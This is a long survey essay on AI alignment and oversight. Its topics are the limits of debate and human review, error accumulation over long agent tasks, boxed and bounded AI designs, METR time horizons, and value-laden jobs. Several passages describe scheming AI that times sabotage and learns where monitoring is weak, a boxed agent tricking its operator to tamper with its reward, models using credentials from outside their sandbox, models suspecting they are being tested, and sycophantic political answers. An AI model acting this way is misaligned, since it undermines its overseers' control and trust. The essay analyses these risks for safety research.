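This definition of conceptual research excludes work whose predictions people can test, even if it needs deep thought. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, was a huge conceptual advance but doesn't count. One commenter thought this made normal science look easier to check than it is. He had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. He suspected one experiment had measured how long the chemicals took to leave the gap between brain cells instead. Repeating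 the experiments would only have confirmed both figures, and somebody had to think of the mistaken assumption before anyone could test for it. Carlsmith replied that people could still test the idea once an AI had suggested it. But testing it wouldn't show how many other ideas the AI had missed.

Carlsmith would therefore have AI do a lot of experimental alignment research first, and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. He would even consider using AIs that might be scheming, as a dangerous and temporary measure, if people could check the experiments robustly enough. But the most important check in the plan, the decision to trust an AI with alignment research, would still rely partly on the least reliable kind of checking. Carlsmith accepts that this decision will be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different experiments into an overall judgement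 of the risk.

Expert review has its own weaknesses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that people often cite human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what the human checks or recording how often the human is right. An unreliable reviewer can make an untested result look verified. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argued that if copies of one model, or a few similar models, do most of the research and reviewing, they may all make the same mistake. Human science corrects many of its errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another.

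### Slop

Slop is work that looks good but has little value. An AI can produce it without trying to deceive anyone, and every result in it can be correct.

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives mechanistic interpretability as an example from human research. Researchers in this field study a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its behaviour. The field attracted a rush of new researchers, who could often explain perhaps 40–60% of some behaviour by a standard measure and get interesting-looking results. But the explanations may need to cover 99% or more to be useful for safety. The work wasn't wrong, but it was easy to mistake for progress towards the real goal. The field eventually corrected itself, partly because other researchers criticised it.

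AI could make this problem much worse, because it will probably speed up experiments before it gets better at deciding what to measure. A field might then produce a hundred times as many papers while hardly getting better at recognising the useful ones. Markets have a similar problem with products that customers can't judge. Leike gives the example of food supplements, which often lack the ingredients or benefits their makers claim.

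Training can also encourage slop. Developers often train models by having people choose the better of two answers. Leike told 80,000 Hours that this teaches a model to avoid the mistakes people would find, when developers want it to avoid every mistake it knows about. The difference matters little on easy tasks, where people find nearly every mistake, but they miss more on hard tasks. A model that does well on work people can check may therefore do less well on work they can't.

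Leike wrote in January 2026 that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite spending much of 2025 on them. He was still optimistic, because he expected that an AI with roughly human ability would produce research that human experts could understand, and that researchers could have it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repeating experiments protects against flukes, but it wouldn't have helped the interpretability researchers, whose results could be repeatable and still explain too little.

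### Experiments on assisted judging

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AIs, can supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, one of its main methods, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

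Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In 896 sessions, the participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, both before and after three rounds of debate or of advice from a single adviser. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time.

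In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers deliberately included about equal numbers of people who began with correct and incorrect general beliefs about the topic.

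Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a situation closer to everyday use, in which people know an AI is usually right but sometimes wrong. In their first study, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then talked to an AI and answered again. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time.

| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
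|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with an AI | 55% | 71% |

Debate helped people in both studies that tested it, and a single adviser did not. The adviser was especially harmful when it was wrong and the person was right. In sessions where this happened, Rahman and colleagues found that about half of the judgements changed from right to wrong. Random guessing would have scored 50% in all of these experiments, and even the best result from Carro and colleagues, which combined several people's votes, left about a third of the answers wrong. This is an improvement, but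 it falls far short of the catch rates that would make an untrustworthy system safe to use.

Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Showing them arguments for both sides first helped when the AI was wrong but made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. The half who also received the AI's suggestions about what to look up got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

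The models in these two studies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are very old. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as AI improves.

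Weaker AIs are less dependable judges than these results for people might suggest. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges without planting beliefs in them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no significant change. A developer who wants to use weak, trusted AIs to supervise stronger ones would have to test each judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites tests in four games, including one about hiding flaws in code. Debate worked best, but every method became less effective as the supervised system became stronger.

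AI help seems to work best when it points people to something they can check for themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a court may rule for one side because the other never responded. An AI assistant compared each case with the legal requirements and cited the documents behind its recommendations. For requirements that took a lot of searching, it reduced errors among 66 law students by up to 62% and saved up to 34% of their time. The students could understand the documents once they found them, so the experiment tested help with tedious work rather than work beyond their skill.

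*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested AI judges on code and logic, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and that further rounds of argument added almost nothing. It recommends first checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge should then use a criticism as a reason to look for a problem, not as evidence that there is one. People find this difficult too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts tended to rely too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence.

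In most of these experiments, people judge one short answer at a time, whereas an AI research team could produce thousands of experiments and millions of lines of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using these oversight methods in production, and no research on how people could oversee this much AI output.

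## Arguments and measurements on autonomy, access and length of task

When an AI produces more work than people can check, they have to trust it more if it makes more decisions by itself, can change more things, or works longer before anyone looks at the results.

An AI that maintains a hospital's software could suggest one change at a time for an engineer to approve, or make changes whenever it judged them useful. It could work on a copy of the software or on the live system that holds patients' records. The hospital could give it an afternoon's task or leave it running for a month. Five minutes of unsupervised work on the live system may be less safe than a month on a copy, if engineers test the result before installing it. Some jobs allow little choice about these conditions. For example, an AI can't defend a live network without some access to it.

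### How small errors add up

Suppose an AI has a chance p of making a serious error each time it acts, and that one error doesn't affect the chance of another. Over n actions, the chance of at least one serious error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious error on each action, it has about a 2% chance of making at least one over 200 actions and about an 86% chance over 20,000. To bring the risk of the longer job down to 1%, its developers would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 2 million.

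Supervision can reduce p, because errors that a reviewer catches in time no longer count towards it. Catching 90% of errors reduces the risk over 20,000 actions from 86% to about 18%, and catching 99% reduces it to about 2%. But reviewing all 20,000 actions at one minute each would take more than eight working weeks, so anyone who wants the AI to save time will be tempted to skip most of the review.

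Access affects which errors are serious. Deleting a file matters little if the AI is working on a copy. Backups, spending limits and a delay before changes take effect similarly let people repair damage that would otherwise be permanent. All of these lower p without making the AI more careful.

### Why deliberate misconduct is different

The formula assumes that errors happen at random, but a scheming AI would choose when to cause harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has hidden aims and would sabotage its work at a good opportunity. Over 20,000 actions, the risk of sabotage stays at or below 1% rather than rising to 86%, because in the other 99% of cases the model has no such aims. Sabotage could do far more damage than a random error, though, since the model would pick the most harmful moment and all its copies might pick the same one.

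If errors are independent, 30,000 actions without a serious error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The same record gives no such assurance about a schemer, and giving the schemer more access because of that record could create the opportunity it was waiting for.

Longer jobs help a scheming AI because they give it time to learn where the monitoring is weak and to split a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. In Carlsmith's comparison of the gains and risks of misbehaving, more time raises the AI's chance of success. Greater access raises that chance more directly. Restricting access therefore protects against both accidents and sabotage, while a low average error rate is evidence only about accidents.

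### Two designs that keep the job small

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that extremely capable AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, rather than a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost anything people wanted. His example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe is language translation. A good translator may need to know a lot about medicine or politics, but Drexler held that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task. Developers could also constrain a system by restricting the information and resources it receives, even if nobody understood its inner workings.

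Drexler thought bounded services would reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but not solve it, because the services could still help someone build a dangerous agent or give more power to people with bad intentions. He also wanted more research on how to prevent a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, kept the single agent and tried to prove that it would not seek power. Their agent learns by reinforcement, so it tries to maximise a reward, which in this case is a number that a human operator types in. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would normally have reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward and to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

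Their solution is to put the agent's computer in a sealed room with the operator. The agent can only print text on a screen, and it is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. Its text can affect the outside world only after its rewards for that episode are final, so power outside the room can't increase them. The design limits autonomy, access and length of task.

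The agent also has to believe that power outside is useless. It might come to think that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into having someone alter that memory later. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the agent's experience would contradict this theory. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that require little memory to work out what happens during an episode. A theory that requires ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to

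β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller β is, the more heavily the agent penalises theories that need a lot of memory.

The safety proof requires demanding assumptions. The true theory of the world must be among those the agent considers, so the agent must in effect simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Any sufficiently accurate theory in which the agent could gain reward through events outside the room must use more memory than the true theory. The computer must also be free from tampering. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

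"Eventually" is a serious limitation, because the proof doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues have only informal reasons to expect safety before then. One is that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. It is that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it would need an impossible amount of computing power.

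Even with a perfect box, the operator must judge whether a convincing answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues reply that operators could learn from bad answers and try again, because the agent would have no goals outside the room. That is reasonable for a proposed medical treatment that researchers will test carefully, but much less so for advice during a nuclear crisis.

### What the limits cost

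An obvious objection is that these limits make AI less useful. A boxed system can't repair a live server or run a laboratory, and every result has to go through a person, which is slow. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because they don't lose time waiting for people and partly because acting helps them learn. If so, a company that kept its limits could lose customers, or its lead, to one that dropped them.

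Drexler expected competition to do less damage, because he thought companies would have little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI and people could guide and monitor fast research from outside its main loop. Both views could be partly right. Competition might lead companies to gradually stop requiring human approval for small steps, where waiting slows work the most, but leave the large decisions to people. Even then, the small steps may shape the options those people choose between.

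Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many of them had apparently replaced advance approval with watching the agent and stepping in. That protects against harm only if they notice a problem in time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and agents have become much more capable since.

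Limits are easier to keep where they cost little. Teams of agents can write formal proofs for weeks with hardly any access, for example.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

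1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

A horizon of 40 hours describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an AI can safely work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An AI with this horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person a week, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people doing them are more like new recruits than employees who know a project well.

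*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

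The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found, across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

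For most jobs that need trust, a 50% success rate is far too low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. As a rough guide, if an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours failed at a constant rate as it worked, it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

Real failures are less evenly spread. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell in advance which tasks it always completes could give it longer jobs than its average suggests, but without that knowledge they would have to plan for the average.

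Results on tidy tests may also carry over poorly to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of horizons at an 80% success rate, based on METR's trend, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from a general score of AI capability rather than from direct tests by METR, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

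The gap is widest where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Long time horizons are therefore a much stronger argument for giving AI longer jobs where people can already check the work than where they would have to trust it.

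### Right once and right every time

An AI that is usually right may still be unsuitable for a job that requires it to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper used the results to calculate the model's chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, four for each variant.

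The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The table compares some measured results with the results expected if every answer had the same, independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
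| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because their mistakes tend to fall on the same questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The formula for accumulating errors can therefore overestimate the risk of failure for an agent that repeats similar actions.

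Repeated errors are harder to catch by asking again or asking another model. In one group of questions about space and position, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few failures. An AI could do a job correctly hundreds of times and then fail consistently on a case that looks almost identical.

These error rates are probably higher than those in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is worse than the best models, and nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times in a row. The models also had no tools and answered in a single step, whereas an agent can often check its work.

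Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. An AI that counts missile launchers in satellite photographs may therefore need closer supervision than one that does difficult mathematics, even though counting looks easier.

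### Crossing the limits of a sandbox

Limits on an AI's access fail if it finds a way around them and uses it. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that keeps an agent away from other systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

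Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe, high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and the improvement on Mythos 5 is large. Still, at 3.1% per scenario, the chance of at least one breach across 22 independent scenarios would be about even. Ordinary tasks should offer fewer opportunities for a breach than a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses. The percentages also don't measure motive. An agent might use a stray password because that is the quickest way to finish its task. This wouldn't be scheming, but it would still break a limit that the operators were relying on.

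Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

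Researchers would normally compare a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. When 96% of runs show signs of suspicion, only four in a hundred are left for comparison, and those four may be unusual in other ways. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Suspicion doesn't prove that the model would behave worse in real work, but the rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so they are weak grounds for giving a model wider access. An operator who needs to keep an agent away from a password would do better to remove the password.

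## Arguments about jobs that call for value judgements

Operators can restrict an agent's access more easily than they can remove value judgements from its job. A job is value-laden if the right answer depends on contested judgements about what is good or fair. People can't check such an answer as they would check a proof, because they disagree about what would make it right. If early transformative systems could do enough useful work without taking on value-laden jobs, they wouldn't need a deep grasp of human values, and the minimal alignment target would be much lower.

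### The case for leaving values to people

Paul Christiano made an early version of this case in a 2015 Arbital essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which describes two kinds of AI that learn what a person wants. An ambitious learner infers the person's preferences about the distant future well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. A narrow learner infers the person's immediate aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. It may correct mistakes the person would recognise, but it doesn't adopt a wildly different plan because it predicts that the plan would better serve the person's deepest values.

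Christiano thought that nobody knew how to build the ambitious kind even with unlimited computing power, partly because people are uncertain and inconsistent about questions like how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. The narrow kind looks easier but seems to give up too much, since a clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people.

He thought an AI could do more than it first appears without knowing people's ultimate values. People have many clear aims even when those values are unclear, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding the world better. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these aims and let people decide what to do with the results. It could also catch mistakes in people's deliberation without knowing what they should conclude. The AI would still need a robust idea of "meaningful control", but people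 probably agree more about that than about ethics.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt applies a similar division of labour to AI risk as a whole. AIs would align their successors, deal with outside dangers and make strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AIs would try to keep people's options open. If the AIs were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could also make the strategic decisions until later AIs were ready to do so.

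Greenblatt's proposal keeps the largest value decisions away from AI, but the AIs' own work would still take a lot of judgement and wouldn't be value-neutral. He wants them to be competent at work that is messy, hard to check and "philosophically loaded", and he suggests the judgement of top human experts as a reasonable target.

### How values enter technical work

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) classed harmful side effects as a problem of giving a system the wrong objective. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to patch its software as fast as possible, and the AI restarts a server that nurses are using. Everyone would agree this was a mistake, so a narrow learner could learn to avoid it. Deciding whether to take the appointment system offline for a day to protect patients' records is harder, because somebody has to weigh privacy against delayed treatment, and engineering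 alone can't settle that.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. People might solve them before building advanced AI, teach AI to solve them, or halt technological progress and think for thousands of years. They might also build AIs that obey their users and hope that enough users care about getting the answers right. Dai thought competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses made each of these approaches likely to go wrong.

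He later connected the argument to the jobs that early AI might do. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists philosophical competence as necessary for AI that assists with safety research. For example, a researcher who wants to make a model less manipulative has to decide whether choosing the most moving true story counts as manipulation. A strategist has to decide how much danger a company may impose on everyone else to stay ahead of a more reckless rival.

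Dai also doubts that developers can train this skill in the usual way. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators of the time often gave four or six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, and developers could always photograph more hands. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai expected. Good philosophical writing, however, is scarce and slow to produce, and people can't easily tell whether an AI is getting better at philosophy.

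One critic replied that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The critic also saw no reason to worry more about plausible but bad philosophy than about plausible but bad economic policy. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but might use future technology to make mistaken values permanent. The critic also assumes that people can recognise bad philosophy, but philosophers from different traditions disagree about what counts as bad. Another commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* wrote that ChatGPT seemed to favour the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities, and that friends from the rival continental tradition disliked this.

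### Asking people and waiting

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), accepts that alignment needs some philosophy, because AIs will have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. But he thinks people can postpone most of it. An AI doesn't need sophisticated ethics to know that its developers don't want it to kill people, escape or lie about its motives. Most philosophical mistakes aren't permanent disasters, and a well-behaved AI that is unsure can often ask. He would have AIs begin with experimental alignment research and, more controversially, a good deal of conceptual research, such as building safety cases. Those AIs could then help people work out how to handle the more delicate questions.

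Asking operators about value judgements may take less time than it seems. If an AI takes 20,000 actions and asks about 1% of them, its operators have 200 questions to answer, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. Choosing the right 1% is harder, because an AI that doesn't notice a value judgement won't ask about it.

The way an AI asks can also change the answer. Carlsmith treats manipulation as an urgent exception to his plan, because almost any advanced AI that works with people could manipulate them, even if its job is purely technical. In a similar vein, Dai told Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about obedient AI, in 2019 that some questions might corrupt the values of the person answering them. Shah suggested that the AI could hold those questions back while it helped people work out which ones were dangerous. That could work for deciding how to settle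 other planets, which can wait, but it would be much less useful in an epidemic, where waiting is also a decision about whom to protect.

### Five jobs from neutral to laden

Patching a known software flaw calls for few value judgements. Engineers agree that the patch should remove the flaw and keep everything else working. They may disagree about how long the system can be offline, but they can usually settle that before the AI starts.

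Designing a vaccine involves more judgement. Trials can measure how well it protects people and how often it harms them, but someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable. The designers may also have to choose between a vaccine that works slightly better and one that poor countries can store without freezers. Regulators and health agencies can make many of these choices in advance, so the AI doesn't have to.

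Values are harder to separate from the work when an AI chooses which research to fund. The AI can estimate what each project might achieve, but choosing between dementia research and malaria research means comparing benefits to different people in different countries. A funder could give the AI exact weights for those benefits, but few funders have them, so the AI would have to choose the missing weights itself. Even in pure mathematics, people disagree about whether AI should aim to solve famous problems or to help people understand them.

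Mediation calls for even more value judgements, because the parties are often arguing about what is fair. They can reject a proposed settlement, which gives them some protection, and experiments can measure how often people accept an AI mediator's proposals. But a weaker party may accept an unfair offer because it has no better choice. The mediator can also influence the result by choosing which compromises to mention.

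Advice on moral questions calls for the most value judgement. A hospital that asks whether to give a scarce drug to the youngest patients or the sickest is mostly asking for a value judgement. An AI could do a more neutral version of the job by setting out the arguments and predicting the effects of each policy. Similarly, an AI that only estimates the cost of research projects makes far fewer value judgements than one that chooses which projects to fund.

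A job can be neutral in content and still have effects that call for value judgements. Suppose police forces read messages through a flaw in a popular phone, and an AI fixes the flaw. The patch protects dissidents from a dictatorship, but it also protects kidnappers from the police. Similarly, a country that vaccinates only its own people or secures only its own computers may gain power over its neighbours, even if the AI did exactly what it should. The AI needs little understanding of values to do this work, but somebody has to decide who benefits from it.

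Making the AI more obedient doesn't solve this problem, just as it doesn't for coordination tools. Dai pointed out that AIs loyal to their overseers or developers, rather than to their users, would give those overseers or developers "tremendous power". Shah preferred that arrangement to giving every user a powerful and fully obedient AI, and hoped that wider governance would stop people from seriously harming one another. For these jobs, the rules about who may direct an AI matter as much as the AI's motives.

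### Tests of political judgement

An AI adviser or mediator should at least give similar answers to similar questions, whoever is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested this by asking six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, multiple-choice political questions and changing only what the asker said about themselves. The study collected 30,990 answers. The table shows results for the 500 questions that most divide American Democrats and Republicans.

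| How the asker described themselves | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the same model's result with no description |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, adding one sentence about the asker moved every model from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. When the models were asked which answer an undescribed asker wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. The usual left-leaning result may therefore arise partly because the models answer as if a left-leaning researcher were testing them. A mediator that behaved like this could tell each side what it wanted to hear. However, multiple-choice answers may not predict behavior in long conversations well, and the study didn't test mediation.

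*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a political questionnaire to eight small open models in 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, instructions and answer format all significantly affected the results.

Testing whether a model helps both sides equally well may be more useful than asking for its opinions. Anthropic's Paired Prompts method gives a model the same task from opposing political viewpoints and compares the answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) produced 3,240 new pairs for such tests, covering 60 categories and nine types of task. Evaluators can run these tests without deciding which side is right, but someone still has to decide which views deserve equal treatment.

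### Tests of moral judgement

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged who was at fault. Small changes, such as a different location, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as the models disagreed with themselves when asked again. Telling the same story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

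Changing the instructions for giving a verdict had an even larger effect. The models gave the same verdict under different structured instructions only 67.6% of the time, and under all three sets of instructions in only 35.7% of cases. The second figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because one set of instructions produced free-form advice that another model had to sort into five categories. When two people sorted a sample of that advice, they agreed only 66% of the time. Verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, where people are also most likely to want advice.

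Models can identify more of what matters in a dilemma than they mention in their ordinary answers. MoReBench scores those answers against checklists written by philosophers. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that this is unfair, because a good answer needn't mention every consideration on a list. They asked models to write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, while its ordinary answers covered 70.9%.

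But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, covered 81.2%, and a slightly larger version covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A test that barely separates tiny models from leading ones probably measures little of the judgement needed for difficult advice, since knowing that honesty and kindness both matter is much easier than deciding between them.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to test philosophical skill more directly. They reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an argument is good. They collected 951 criticisms of philosophical and political positions, rated each by hand, and compared models' ratings with their own.

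One item is a joke argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection sounds clever but is wrong, because that premise only describes what she believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, three human raters scored the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 scored it at 0.9.

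More capable models generally did better on the dataset, which is reason to doubt that philosophical skill will fall far behind other abilities. But letting models reason for longer usually didn't help. Cooper rated nearly all the criticisms herself, so the test partly measures agreement with her. Models could also score well by recognising the style of the weaker, AI-written criticisms. The dataset partly answers Dai because it shows that people can test some philosophical skill, but it doesn't show that they could recognise philosophy better than their own.

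None of these studies tested models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may give steadier answers.

### Getting help with philosophy

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal is to have philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, even when the philosophers disagree with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. Each grader would have to recognise philosophical work that is better than its own, and small errors in taste could grow from one generation to the next.

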